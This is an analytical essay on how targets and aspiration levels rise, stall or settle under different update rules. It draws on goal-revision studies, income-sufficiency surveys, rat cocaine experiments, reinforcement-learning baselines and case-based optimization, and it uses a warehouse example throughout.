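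The pull toward the anchor has to grow with the distance from it. If the manager subtracts a flat five crates each month, the growing warehouse still gains five and has no limit. The anchor also has to stay fixed. *Learning enables adaptation* points out that if the latest payoff replaces the anchor, the rule turns into averaging, and the target follows the results wherever they go.

The table shows how a reset and a pull affect targets that start at 100. The manager hits each target exactly, except under the two record rules, where results scatter with s = 5. For the two schedules of shrinking raises, the step count restarts at each reset.

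| Rule | Left alone | Back to 100 every January | 10% pull towards 100 each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | no limit | peaks at 210 | approaches 200 |
| Add 10% | no limit | peaks at 285 | adds 10 a month, no limit |
| 10 + 0.8·r | falls towards 50 | never above 100 | falls towards 67 |
| Record, results around the target | climbs about 2 a month | about 122 by December | hovers around 120 |
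| Record, results around 100 | no limit, but about 119 after 10,000 months | about 108 by December | hovers around 105 |
| Raises of 10/n | no limit | peaks at 130 | peaks at 117, then sinks towards 100 |
| Halving raises | approaches 120 | stays below 120 | peaks at 115, then sinks towards 100 |

Exponential growth is the hardest to limit. When the target grows by 10% a month, a pull of 10% slows the growth to a steady ten crates a month but doesn't stop it. The target levels off only if the pull is stronger than the growth rate; with a pull of 15%, it levels off at 300. In the third row, the anchor lies above the level at which the rule settles, so the pull keeps the target higher than it would otherwise be.

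Two milder rules slow a rise without necessarily ending it. The first ignores small improvements, as with the records Wergen discusses, which count only if they beat the old one by a minimum margin. Where results scatter around the target, a margin of one standard deviation cuts the drift from 0.4s a round to 0.24s, and a margin of two cuts it to 0.05s, but it never reaches zero. The second penalizes each rise. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a person loses utility whenever spending goes above its previous peak. If the loss is large enough relative to the person's discount rate (the rate at which later utility counts for less), a new peak is never worthwhile, so the old one is permanent. If the loss is smaller, the person waits until they are richer and then raises the peak.

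### Endless raises towards a bounded target

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among the same few options, such as restaurants, without knowing how good each one is on average. The person keeps trying different options while all of them fall short of the target. In most rounds the target moves part of the way towards the best average result so far. In certain rounds, which become rarer but never stop, the person sets the target a fixed amount h above that average.

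If the best average is 100, h is 20 and the target closes half its gap to that average each time, the target falls from 120 to 110, 105, 102.5 and so on until the next push returns it to 120. The pushes do not accumulate, because each starts from what the person has achieved, not from the previous target.

This target is bounded, but the person does not settle for less than the best option. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that, with probability 1, the share of choices that go to the best option approaches 100%. Without the pushes, a person whose first target is too low may stay with a mediocre restaurant forever. Chasparis and colleagues find something similar for groups in coordination games, where players do best if their choices fit together. With rare pushes and slow averaging, the group spends nearly all its time at the outcome that is best for everyone. Both results assume a fixed, finite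 list of options, so the agent cannot get more by adding to the list. Within that list, an agent that checks only whether a result is good enough ends up choosing as a maximiser would.

### When the target is bounded overall

For a rule that depends only on the present target, one test is usually enough. Write f(r) for the next target after the agent has met r, and suppose that a higher r never leads to a lower f(r). The target is bounded overall if there is some level R, at or above the starting point, where

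f(R) ≤ R

If f(R) ≤ R, a target that starts at or below R cannot get past it, because the next target from any level up to R is at most f(R). If no such R exists and f has no sudden jumps, the target rises every round and grows without limit, since it could level off only where f(r) = r. The rule 10 + 0.8·r keeps the target bounded from a start of 100, since f(100) = 90. The rule r + 10 does not, because f(r) is greater than r at every level. A rule that caps the target at R meets the condition by construction.

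When raises depend on the number of rounds, the target stays bounded only if the raises have a finite sum. For a group, the first test still works if no member's rule sets a lower target after a higher result. It is enough to find a level R such that, when everyone is at R, nobody's next target is higher than R.

When luck affects results, the test has to hold for the luckiest possible result. Take the record rule with a 10% pull towards 100, and suppose luck can add or remove up to ten crates, with every amount equally likely. At a target of 200, the luckiest result raises the target by ten and the pull lowers it by ten, so the target never passes 200. On average it stays around 125. If luck follows a normal curve instead, there is no luckiest possible result, so no level is strictly safe and the manager can only say that a very high target is very unlikely.

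The test shows only that a ceiling exists, and that ceiling may be very high. With a = 10 and b = 0.999, a target that starts at 100 crates has a ceiling of 10,000 crates and takes 57 years of monthly raises to reach 5,000.

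## Rising reference levels measured in people, animals and learning machines

Only observation can show which update rules people and animals follow. Psychologists have studied students' goals, economists have studied people's ideas of a sufficient income, and neuroscientists have studied rats that take cocaine. Anyone can read a learning program's update rule in its code, though a number that looks like a rising target sometimes isn't one.

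### Goals after success and failure

Suppose a student has ten days to summarise 70 pages of a textbook. She plans to do seven pages on the first day but manages ten. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who explain human behaviour by control theory, would expect her to ease off. In their account, one feedback loop works to close the gap between her progress and her goal, and a second monitors how fast that gap is closing. With 60 pages left and nine days to go, she can lower her daily goal to 6.7 pages. If she had managed only four, she would have to raise it to 7.3.

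Albert Bandura, another psychologist, expected the opposite. In his theory, people set a goal above their present level and then work to close the gap. Success makes them more confident, so they set a higher goal, but they lose confidence and settle for a lower one when they fail.

Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, combined the results of earlier studies and found the pattern that Bandura expected. People generally raised their goals after success, or at least kept them, and lowered them after failure. (The number of studies is unclear. The abstract gives 28, while the methods section gives 37, of which 21 had figures suitable for pooling.)

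The pooled figures are correlations between how far the result lay above or below the goal and how far the person then moved the goal. The average correlation is 0.51, from 29 estimates. It is 0.54 in the five estimates that cover only successes and 0.43 in the seven that cover only failures, and revision was significantly weaker after failure (p = 0.036). Goals therefore seem to rise somewhat more readily after success than they fall after failure, but with so few estimates the margins of error are wide, from 0.27 to 0.80 for success and from 0.20 to 0.65 for failure.

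A correlation also gives no information about how *much* people move their goals, only about how consistently the two differences go together. If one student raises her goal by a tenth of every surplus and another raises hers by nine tenths, both have a correlation of 1. The share k of the gap that a goal closes in one round is

k = correlation × (standard deviation of the revisions ÷ standard deviation of the gaps)

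With a correlation of 0.51, k is about 0.26 if the revisions vary half as much as the gaps, and about 0.05 if they vary a tenth as much. The weaker correlation after failure could therefore mean that people adjust their goals by a smaller share of a shortfall than of a surplus, which would make the goals drift upward. It could also mean that they adjust by the same share on average but less consistently after failure, which would not cause upward drift.

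Theobald and colleagues point out a further problem with the two differences. Both subtract the present goal, so an unusually high goal lowers both, and this alone produces a correlation. If the present goal, the result and the next goal were unrelated numbers with the same spread, the two differences would correlate at exactly 0.5, almost the same as the pooled figure of 0.51. Real goals resemble the ones before them, which makes the artefact smaller. If successive goals correlate at 0.75 and the results are unrelated to either, the correlation between the differences falls to 0.25. Some of the pooled correlation may well come from the subtraction.

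The evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its strength, because some experimenters controlled the feedback themselves. In one of the reviewed experiments, Tolli and Schmidt (2008) manipulated what people heard about their success at anagrams. Positive feedback made people more confident, and the more confident ones raised their goals. Negative feedback had the reverse effect.

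Theobald and colleagues also suggest how both theories could be right. The textbook pages add up to a fixed total, so a good day leaves less to do. A student who learns 30 French words a day has no such total, and she can try for more if 30 turn out to be easy. People would ease off after success in the first case and aim higher in the second. This fits a 1982 study by Campion and Lord of students whose exam grades counted towards a course grade. Many of those who missed their target on one exam aimed higher on the next, and they usually lowered their goal for the whole course only after repeated failures. Only three studies cover goals that add up to a larger one, so the suggestion needs more testing. If it is right, people's goals rise after success mainly when no larger goal limits them.

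Goals ratchet upward most clearly in tasks that people value for their own sake. In experiments by Wang and Mukhopadhyay (2012) on activities such as exercise and saving money, people raised their goals markedly after success and lowered them less after failure. With anagrams, which they did for outside reasons, people lowered their goals markedly after failure and hardly raised them after success. One of these experiments had only 42 participants. Timing also matters, as athletes who missed their goals were more likely to lower them in the second half of the season, when little time remained to catch up.

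None of this shows where people's goals end up after many rounds, because most of the studies recorded a goal only twice. Nearly all the participants were university students, and some studies measured goals in grades, so a student who already had an A could not aim higher.

### What people call a sufficient income

Economists at Leiden University found a similar effect for income in the 1970s. They asked people what household income they would call very low, low, insufficient, just sufficient, good and very good. People with higher incomes named higher figures at every level. The economists called this preference drift, and van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, puts it at roughly 0.6 in logarithms. This means that someone who earns twice as much as another person names a sufficient income 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as high. In a 1997 survey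 of West German workers the drift was slightly weaker, at 0.53 on average and 0.54 for "just sufficient", so doubling income raises the "just sufficient" figure by a factor of 1.45.

Because the drift is less than 1, a person who keeps chasing a sufficient income should eventually catch up with it. For someone who lives alone, van Praag's estimates from the German survey come to

ln(sufficient income) = 3.558 + 0.539 · ln(own income)

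with incomes in German marks a month. Someone with 1,500 marks would call about 1,810 just sufficient. On reaching 1,810, the same person would want 2,000, and after that 2,110. The series approaches 2,250 marks, where the income a person has and the income that seems sufficient are the same. This is the rule of a fixed raise plus a share of the result, applied to logarithms. Even the income that people call "very good" has such a meeting point, at about 10,200 marks.

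If the drift were 1, there would be no meeting point, and a person who wanted 10% more would still want 10% more after getting it. The psychologists Brickman and Campbell, who called this the hedonic treadmill, tended towards that view, as did the economist Richard Easterlin. Van Praag could not confirm it. In his estimate for Germany, people lose slightly more than half of the initial satisfaction from a raise as their standards adjust.

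These figures compare different people at one time and don't track anyone whose income rises. People with expensive tastes may look for better-paid jobs, which would make the drift seem larger than it is. The meeting point could also rise if everyone around a person gets richer, because that could raise the constant 3.558. An income that someone calls sufficient isn't necessarily their target, since they can think 2,250 marks is enough and still work hard for 4,000.

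### Cocaine use in rats

In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob published an experiment in which rats could press a lever for infusions of cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day took a low, steady amount, while those with six hours took more and more, eventually three times as much. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017), Keramati, Durand and colleagues attribute the difference to a set point that moves.

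In their model, cocaine quickly raises some internal quantity, which then falls as the body eliminates the drug. They think the quantity may be the background level of dopamine in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward. The rat takes cocaine to bring this quantity up to its set point, and has no reason to go beyond it. Real rats' behaviour fits this two-sided target fairly well. They begin a session with a burst of infusions and then settle to a steady rate. If each infusion contains more cocaine, they take fewer, so the total hardly changes.

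The set point rises a little with each infusion and falls slowly without the drug. After a one-hour session, 23 hours are enough for it to return to its earlier level. After a six-hour session, 18 hours are too few, so the next day starts from a higher level. The rat then needs more cocaine to stay at that level, because the body eliminates more of it per hour at higher concentrations.

In the simulations, the set point breaks even when a session lasts three hours, which leaves 21 hours to recover. If both rates were constant, an hour of access would therefore raise the set point seven times as much as an hour without the drug lowers it. For example, if an hour of access adds 7 units and an hour without the drug removes 1, a six-hour session adds 42 units and the following 18 hours remove 18, so the set point gains 24 units a day. A one-hour session adds only 7 units, which are gone before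 the next session.

This set point rises when the rat reaches it, but it also comes down. When Ahmed and Koob cut access from six hours a day to one for rats whose intake had escalated, their intake gradually declined, and it declined faster with one hour a week. The model reproduces both results and predicts that five weeks of reduced access would be too short for a complete recovery.

It is harder to say whether intake levels off if long access continues. It has to in Keramati and colleagues' model, because they give the set point a fixed maximum on the grounds that no biological quantity can be infinite. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the model is not evidence for a ceiling. *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* reports a more recent experiment in which rats took significantly more cocaine in long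 sessions nine to fourteen than in the first. The researchers conclude that intake was still escalating in the third week. But they compared these sessions with the first, so intake could have levelled off by the ninth session and given the same result.

In the same experiment, intake also rose during the short daily sessions, which is a difficulty for the model. Other researchers have replicated the original contrast. In *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity*, rats with short access kept their intake stable, while rats with long access escalated.

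There is some direct evidence that rats' need for reward changes. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, a review, describes measurements of the weakest electrical brain stimulation that a rat finds rewarding. In rats with six hours of access to cocaine, this threshold rose from session to session and did not return to normal in between. It rose before their cocaine intake did, and the two were closely correlated. The threshold did not rise in rats with one hour of access. This pattern is expected if a reference level is rising, but the correlation cannot rule out other causes. The more recent experiment favours one of these, incentive salience, which is the power of a drug and its cues to attract an animal. On that explanation, rats may take more because the drug attracts them more, and their set point need not change.

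### A baseline that rises without being a target

Many learning programs contain a number that rises with success, like a rising target. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One common version, policy-gradient learning, gives each action a probability and adjusts the probabilities after each reward. If the reward is above a baseline, the action becomes more likely, and if it is below, less likely. The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected reward, so it rises as the program improves, and a reward that was above it early in training can be below it later.

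Still, the baseline does not change the average direction of learning. Suppose a program is equally likely to pick action A, which has a reward of 10, or action B, which has a reward of 12. A single number θ (the log-odds of picking B) controls the probabilities. With no baseline, the program raises θ by 6 after each B and lowers it by 5 after each A, so θ rises by 0.5 on average. (In practice, a small learning rate scales all these steps down.) With a baseline of 11, B scores +1 and A scores −1, and the program raises θ by 0.5 after either action. The average is the same, but the steps no longer vary. Even with a baseline of 1,000, far above both rewards, the program lowers θ by 494 after each B and raises it by 495 after each A, so the average rise is still 0.5.

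The baseline cancels because the probabilities always add up to 1. If π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ stands for the rate of change as the program's parameters vary, the baseline's average contribution is the baseline multiplied by

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

This works as long as the baseline does not depend on which action the program picks. The baseline can depend on the situation, and Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that using the situation's expected value leaves the least noise. In practice, programs have to estimate how much better an action is than average, and a poor estimate can add bias.

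So a program with a rising baseline is as much a maximiser as one without a baseline, because the baseline doesn't affect which option it chooses, as the target doesn't in the linear case.

Such a program may still resemble a person whose standards rise. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define an agent's happiness as the difference between how well things turn out and how well the agent expected them to, leaving aside whether it feels anything. They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however large its rewards, and they link this to the hedonic treadmill. Yet the agent's preferences stay the same. Once it has learned that B gives a reward of 12, another 12 brings it no happiness, but it still picks B every time. If people work in a similar way, the fading pleasure of a raise does not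 prove that they now need more.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness on data from a smartphone experiment, in which 18,420 people chose between gambles and sure rewards and rated their happiness as they went along. The definition fitted the ratings about as well as the simpler idea that happiness is the total reward so far, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.59. They call the comparison inconclusive.

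### Programs that look for a good enough action

A target does affect behaviour in a program that stops searching once it finds something good enough. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, built one for tasks where trial and error is expensive, such as when a robot may break. The designer sets an overall target, and the program explores until it finds an action whose estimated value exceeds its aspiration level for the current situation. It keeps to that action unless the value drops below that level.

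The aspiration level is a mixture:

aspiration level = β · (overall target) + (1 − β) · (value of the best known action)

Here β is the fraction by which recent results fall short of the overall target. In one test the program had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, with a target of 195. If recent attempts average 97.5 steps, β is 0.5. If the best known action in some position has an estimated value of 120 more steps, the aspiration level there is 157.5. No known action reaches that level, so the program keeps exploring. Once the average reaches 195, β is 0 and the aspiration level equals the value of the best known action.

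The aspiration level changes constantly, but the overall target stays at 195 unless the designer changes it, so this is not a ratchet. Even when the program succeeds, it does not settle for an inferior action, because with β at 0 every action except the best known one falls short of the aspiration level. It therefore tends to choose as a maximiser would from the actions it knows. It improved faster in the pole-balancing test than the standard methods Tsuboya and colleagues compared it with, and it also did better in a navigation task when the reward was hard to reach.

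A designer could add one line of code that raises the program's overall target whenever the average reaches it. In the pole task, the target would have to stop rising at 200 steps, because every attempt ends there. In a task with no such limit, the program would start exploring again after each success.

### Agents that choose their own goals

The agent in Gershman's *Subjective functions* is the closest of these machines to one that sets itself new goals without end. The agent picks a state of its environment as its goal, such as the exit of a maze, and gets a reward only when it is there. It also needs a rule for picking goals. If it picked the goal with the highest value, it would choose the nearest achievable one over and over. Gershman proposes that it should pick by expected prediction error, which comes to

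U = V − V̂

where V is the value the agent will actually get from pursuing the goal and V̂ is its present estimate of that value. The agent is therefore attracted to goals that will turn out better than it expects. Gershman also describes a mixed version that gives some weight to V itself. With made-up values for three goals, the two versions give these scores:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Half V, half U |
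|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Within reach | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions pick the goal within reach. As the agent learns to reach it, its estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and U falls to 0. The agent is then no longer drawn to that goal and moves on to something it cannot do yet. Gershman expects this to lead to "truly open-ended learning".

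Each goal here is bounded, since the agent has either reached it or not. But the next goal need not be higher than the last in the way that 110 crates is higher than 100. An agent that has learned to leave a maze may next learn to open a box. The list of things it can do grows, while the rule that picks its goals stays the same. No amount of positive surprise is enough for that rule, because more is always better. Gershman's agent therefore has a maximiser setting its goals, whereas in the thermostat example a person with a fixed idea of comfort adjusted the setting.

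The series of new goals may still end. If the environment has a limited number of states and does not change, the agent eventually masters every goal it can reach, and U is 0 for all of them. The pure version then gives no basis for preferring any goal. In the mixed version, the second goal's score drops from 0.5 to 0.3 once the agent has mastered it, so the agent goes back to the first goal, which still scores 0.45. Gershman describes the same change more generally, saying that an agent that gives little weight to V pursues prediction errors until learning has removed most of them, and then maximises value.

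Gershman argues that an agent that chooses its own rewards would gain nothing by making everything rewarding, because it would then expect reward everywhere and never get more than it expected. It could keep its prediction errors large by learning slowly, but then it would get less value.

He also thinks that people choose goals in roughly this way. They tend to prefer tasks at which they are improving, and often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising series pays less in total. These findings fit his proposal, but they also fit several others, including preference drift.

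Gershman reports no experiments with the agent and says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm. One difficulty is that V is unknown in advance, so the agent has to predict which goals will turn out better than expected. He leaves open how well it could do this when there are very many possible goals.

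## Targets that stop at the limit of what can be achieved

Gershman's agent runs out of new goals once it has mastered everything its environment allows. A numerical target can meet a similar limit, because real warehouses fill up. Suppose the growing warehouse has room for 150 crates. This is its capacity, C, the most the manager can achieve with the means available. The target rises by ten a month from 100. The manager can just meet a target of 150 but can't reach the next one, 160. What happens next depends on what the rule does after a failure.

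The limit can also lie within whoever is pursuing the target. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), points out that an animal's top speed restricts what it can do just as its surroundings do. He therefore counts such limits as part of the animal's environment, even though they lie within its body. A lack of the time or skill needed to work out a good plan can limit a person or a program in the same way.

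### Resting, hovering and holding

A target may level off before it reaches capacity. If the manager makes each raise half the size of the last, the target approaches 120, and about 30 places stay empty. The manager meets every target and, like any agent in this position, would gain nothing from expanding what it can achieve, in this case with a larger building.

If the target comes down after a failure, it ends up hovering near the capacity. Say it rises by 10 after a success and falls by 30 after a failure. The manager meets 150, fails at 160 and goes back to 130. Then come 140, 150, 160 and another drop, so every four months bring three successes and one failure. In general, if the target rises by u after a success and falls by d after a failure, it stops drifting only when the rises and falls cancel. If p is the share of rounds that succeed, this means

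p·u = (1 − p)·d, so p = d / (u + d)

Steps of 1 and 3 give 75%, just as steps of 10 and 30 do. The formula doesn't include capacity, so in a larger building the target would settle around a higher level and the manager would fail just as often. The formula also holds when luck plays a part. If the available room varies from month to month, normally distributed around 150 crates with a standard deviation of 5, steps of 1 and 3 crates keep the target around 147, which the manager can meet about three months in four.

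A ratchet lowers the target by less than it raises it, so d is smaller than u, and once the target has reached capacity the manager fails more often than not. With steps of 10 up and 1 down, the manager succeeds in only one month in eleven, because each success raises the target to 160 and it takes ten misses to return to 150. The size of the downward step also affects how hard the manager works. With steps of 10 up and 30 down, some targets are below capacity, and a manager who delivers no more than the target stores 142.5 crates on average, whereas with a downward step of 1 the building is full every month.

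If d is zero, the target holds at 160 and the error never falls below 10. A rule that adds ten crates only raises targets that the manager has met, so it cannot leave the target more than ten above the capacity. Likewise, a target that grows by 10% stops at most 10% above the capacity, and if it starts at 100 it stops at 161. The record rule, which sets the target at the best result so far, stops at 150. The manager can meet that target, but only by filling the building every month.

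### Choosing when nothing is good enough

A manager held at 160 still has to choose among plans. Suppose three plans would leave 120, 135 and 150 crates in the warehouse. The errors are 40, 25 and 10. A manager who wants the smallest error picks the plan that leaves 150, and so does a maximiser. They will agree on any set of plans with certain results, provided that none of the results exceeds the target, because in that case

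error = r − x

and r is the same for every plan. Whichever plan makes r − x smallest also makes x largest. It makes no difference whether the target is one-sided or two-sided, since no plan can overshoot it. A manager with a one-sided target of 120 would have accepted any of the three.

However, the stalled agent maximises only up to r. If the manager places no value on crates beyond the target, the manager will still refuse to trade a guaranteed 150 crates for a 1% chance of a million, a trade that a maximiser would accept.

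When no possible outcome x exceeds the target r, an agent whose value is capped at r makes the same choices as a maximiser, because the smaller of x and r is always x. An agent that minimises the expected squared error from the target is more cautious. Suppose the target is 160 crates, and the choice is between a certain 139 and an even chance of 130 or 150. A maximiser takes the gamble, which averages 140 crates. The squared-error agent takes the certain 139, because the squared error is 441 for that option and averages 500 for the gamble.

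With a squared error, the distance to an unreachable target also matters. When the warehouse holds 150 crates and the target is 160, one more crate would reduce the squared error by 19. If an owner had fixed the target at 1,000, the same crate would reduce it by 1,699. An agent with either target would pick the plan with the most crates, but the agent with the higher target would give up much more to get another one.

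An agent that counts only hits and misses is not a maximiser at all when its target is out of reach. If every plan is certain to fall short, 150 crates are no better to it than none. If results are uncertain, it prefers the plan with the best chance of reaching the target, and that may be a poor plan on average. DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, study an agent of this type. For example, a steady supplier delivers 100 crates on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic one delivers 95, with a standard deviation of 20. Both follow a normal curve. The chances of meeting a target are then:

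| Target | Steady supplier | Erratic supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 84% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 110 | 2% | 23% |

With any target above about 102, the manager prefers the erratic supplier, who is worse on average. If the target stays at 110, that preference never changes. In DellaVigna and LiCalzi's model, the target follows the average of past results, so a few ordinary deliveries from the erratic supplier bring it below 102 and the manager switches to the steady one. DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that, over a fixed and finite set of symmetrical gambles, the agent's choices converge on the gamble with the highest average. The agent chooses as a maximiser does because its target has fallen to a suitable level. It has not become indifferent to risk, and would still gamble if its target were too high.

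### The cost of aiming too high

The agents discussed so far could compare all their options before choosing. An agent that has to find its options by trial and error can do much worse with an unreachable target.

Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, model a searcher who tries one option at random, keeps it if it reaches a threshold and otherwise draws another. The searcher never goes back to a rejected option. Suppose the manager has 100 months and can change suppliers every month. Each supplier always delivers the same amount, and these amounts follow a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The model then gives these averages over the 100 months:

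| Threshold | Average crates a month |
|---|---|
| None (keep the first supplier) | 100 |
| 101 | 104.5 |
| 108 (about the best) | 108.3 |
| 115 | 101 |
| Out of reach | 100 |

A threshold that is seven crates too high costs the manager almost twice as much as one that is seven crates too low. If no supplier can satisfy the manager, she does no better than a manager who keeps the first supplier, and she does worse if each switch costs something.

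Landgren and colleagues prove that when time is limited, the best threshold is finite and above the average option, and that it rises with the time available. They also simulate groups of 100 searchers who judge what is possible only from their own result and the results of those doing better. Searchers who aim above the average of the more successful ones are never satisfied, and comparing upwards lowers results considerably.

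A stalled target therefore leads to maximising only if the agent can tell which option comes closest to the target and can choose it again. A manager who remembered the best supplier they had rejected and went back to it would avoid most of the loss.

### Targets that give way

The other way out is to lower the target. Simon suggests that targets rise when the search is easy and fall when it is hard. He calls this "a vague principle" and gives no formula for it, but it addresses two problems in his theory. He supposes that people take the first satisfactory option they find, but there may be no such option, or so many that the theory predicts almost nothing. Lowering the target makes some option satisfactory, and raising it rules out all but a few. In both cases, the target moves towards the best the person can achieve.

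His example is the sale of a house. Each day the seller sets a price, accepts the best offer above it and otherwise waits. A seller who knew how likely each future offer was could work out the ideal price for each day, which is the amount they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose there is one offer a day, every amount from $100,000 to $200,000 is equally likely, and the house must be sold by the fourth day. On the last day the seller accepts any offer, which is $150,000 on average, so the price on the third day should be $150,000. By the same calculation, it should be $162,500 on the second day and about $169,500 on the first.

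Real sellers rarely know how likely each offer is. Simon thinks they start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust it up or down until they get an offer they accept. He thinks upward and downward adjustments probably differ, but he doesn't suggest which are larger.

### When a moving target finds the best option

A target that adjusts only to results may settle before the agent reaches the best available option. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out what else is needed for the agent to reach it, using the example of a person who repeatedly picks a restaurant. Their theorem depends on exact assumptions about the options, the choice and the target.

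There is a finite number of options. Whenever the agent picks an option, the result is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes and has a finite average and variance. The agent does not know these distributions. It gives each option a score,

score = number of times chosen × (average result − present target)

and picks the option with the highest score. An option it has never tried scores 0. So if everything it has tried is disappointing, all those scores are negative and it tries something new.

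The target is updated by averaging, with upward pushes that become rarer but never stop. Gilboa and Schmeidler call such a target "realistic" because of the averaging and "ambitious" because the pushes continue. The share of rounds with a push must shrink to zero. This happens, for example, if the pushes come only in rounds whose numbers are perfect squares, which make up 10% of the first hundred rounds, 1% of the first ten thousand and 0.1% of the first million.

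Under these conditions, the agent almost surely comes to pick the best option nearly every time, regardless of its starting target or the options' distributions.

The target has to be ambitious because an agent with a realistic one can settle for a worse option. Suppose one restaurant always gives the agent a result of 80 and another always gives 100, and the agent starts at the worse one with a target of 70. That restaurant's score is positive, and it stays positive as the target rises towards 80, because a realistic target never passes the average it is approaching. The better restaurant, still unvisited, scores 0, so the agent never goes there. If the agent instead raises its target to 100 after 1,000 visits, the familiar restaurant's score drops to 1,000 × (80 − 100), or −20,000, and the agent tries the other one. This also works when results vary. Each such increase in the target lowers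 the scores of often-chosen options much more than those of neglected ones, so an option with unlucky early results gets further chances. In the long run, the agent tries every option often enough for its average to become accurate.

An ambitious target also has to be realistic, though. If the target is stuck at 1,000, each visit to the worse restaurant adds 920 to its total disappointment, and each visit to the better one adds 900. The agent always picks the restaurant with the smaller total, which keeps the totals roughly equal, so it splits its visits almost evenly. At a target of 110, the disappointments per visit are 30 and 10, and the better restaurant gets 75% of the visits. At 101 it gets about 95%, and its share approaches 100% as the target falls to 100.

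A high enough starting target can replace the pushes, but it gives a weaker result. Gilboa and Schmeidler sum up the comparison by saying that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations". For any probability short of certainty, some starting target is high enough that the agent will end up with the best option with at least that probability. How high it must be depends on the distributions, which the agent doesn't know.

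The 75% share at a target of 110 means that this agent, too, fails to act as a maximiser when its target stays above what it can achieve. It goes to the worse restaurant every fourth time forever, despite having long known which is better. In *Case-Based Decision Theory and Financial Markets*, Guerdjikova (2004) applies the same scoring method to investors. She finds that the best constant target lies between the averages of the best and second-best options. A lower target may leave the investor with a portfolio that is worse than another in every respect, and a higher one causes endless switching.

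Guerdjikova also shows that investors never settle on one option if their target is the highest single result they have ever had, which is the record rule. That result is above every option's average. Suppose the highest possible result is 120 and two portfolios average 100 and 90. The shortfalls are 20 and 30, so the investor chooses the better portfolio 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, and gets 96 on average instead of 100. Guerdjikova compares this with the finding that real investors trade too often and lose money as a result. Her investors have all the information they need to pick the better portfolio, but they leave it because it disappoints them.

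The switching stops if investors see how every portfolio did in each round, including those they did not choose. All portfolios then have the same number of results, so a higher target lowers every score equally and does not affect which one they choose. Guerdjikova shows that such investors learn to pick the best portfolio whatever their target.

### Options that resemble one another

If there are infinitely many options, the agent may keep trying new ones forever. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this problem would be solved if the agent judged untried options by similar ones it had tried, and they expected much the same theorem to hold. For example, a seller who has charged $20 has some idea of what would happen at $20.01.

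*Case-based learning with different similarity functions* (Guerdjikova, 2008) shows that in general it does not. The outcome depends on how quickly similarity falls as options become more different. If it falls slowly at first and then faster (a concave function), the agent eventually chooses only extreme options, which Guerdjikova calls corners. *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function* (Guerdjikova, 2004) finds that the agent ends up at the best corner. It therefore misses the best option if that option lies somewhere in the middle.

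A manager who can divide orders between two suppliers in any proportion might run into this. Suppose the manager has tried giving all the orders to one supplier and then to the other, and each attempt has a total score of −10. Let the similarity of two divisions be 1 − (difference)², where the difference between the two extremes is 1. An equal split has a similarity of 0.75 to each extreme, so it scores 2 × 0.75 × (−10) = −15. Each extreme still scores −10, because its similarity is 1 to itself and 0 to the other. The manager therefore avoids the equal split without having tried it, because it resembles both of the disappointing attempts.

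If similarity drops quickly at first, the manager does try an equal split. When similarity is (1 − difference)², for example, an equal split has a similarity of only 0.25 to each extreme and scores −5, so the manager tries it. Guerdjikova restores the theorem in roughly this way, by making parts of the similarity function convex and changing the rule for the target. If the function is convex enough, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the best option.

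Even where the theorem holds, it covers much less than we would ask of a maximiser. It concerns the long run and doesn't give a number of rounds after which the agent will have found the best option. The agent always takes the option with the highest current score, without planning ahead or trying options to learn about them. The list of options is also fixed, so the agent learns to go to the best restaurant in town but never opens a better one, and its capacity is the best average on the list.

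### A larger warehouse

In Simon's paper, a person who fails to meet a target can lower it or look for options they had not considered. Simon describes people who rely more on the second response as more persistent. He had seen this response informally when he gave students and friends a problem whose options promised either a large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not work out. They were reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options instead.

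Suppose the manager can add racks. If the target stays at 120 in a building for 150, the manager has no use for them. But if the target holds at 160, the manager could remove the error in any month by adding ten places. Once the manager does this and meets 160, the target rises to 170 and the error is ten again. The target therefore stalls only until the manager adds racks, and each addition leads to a new target that can be met only by adding more.

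A hovering target gives a weaker reason to expand, because the reason comes and goes. More room would help in the month when the manager misses a target of 160, but a month later the target is 130 and there are 20 places to spare. A manager who looked only at the present target would see little sense in a project that takes a year.

Small, quick additions to capacity, by contrast, can make the target rise without limit. If the target rises by 10 after a success and falls by 30 after a failure, and the manager adds four places after every failure, capacity grows by about 0.9 places a month and the target rises with it. Lowering the target after failure is therefore enough to bound it only while capacity is fixed.

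Once a target has caught up with capacity, it can rise no faster than capacity does. If the manager can add two places a month, a target that goes up by ten at a time can rise only once every five months. A rule that adds 5% also slows to two crates a month on average, because in most months the manager misses the target and it doesn't rise. The target grows exponentially only if capacity does too, for example because the profit from each rack pays for more racks.

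### How high the stall can be

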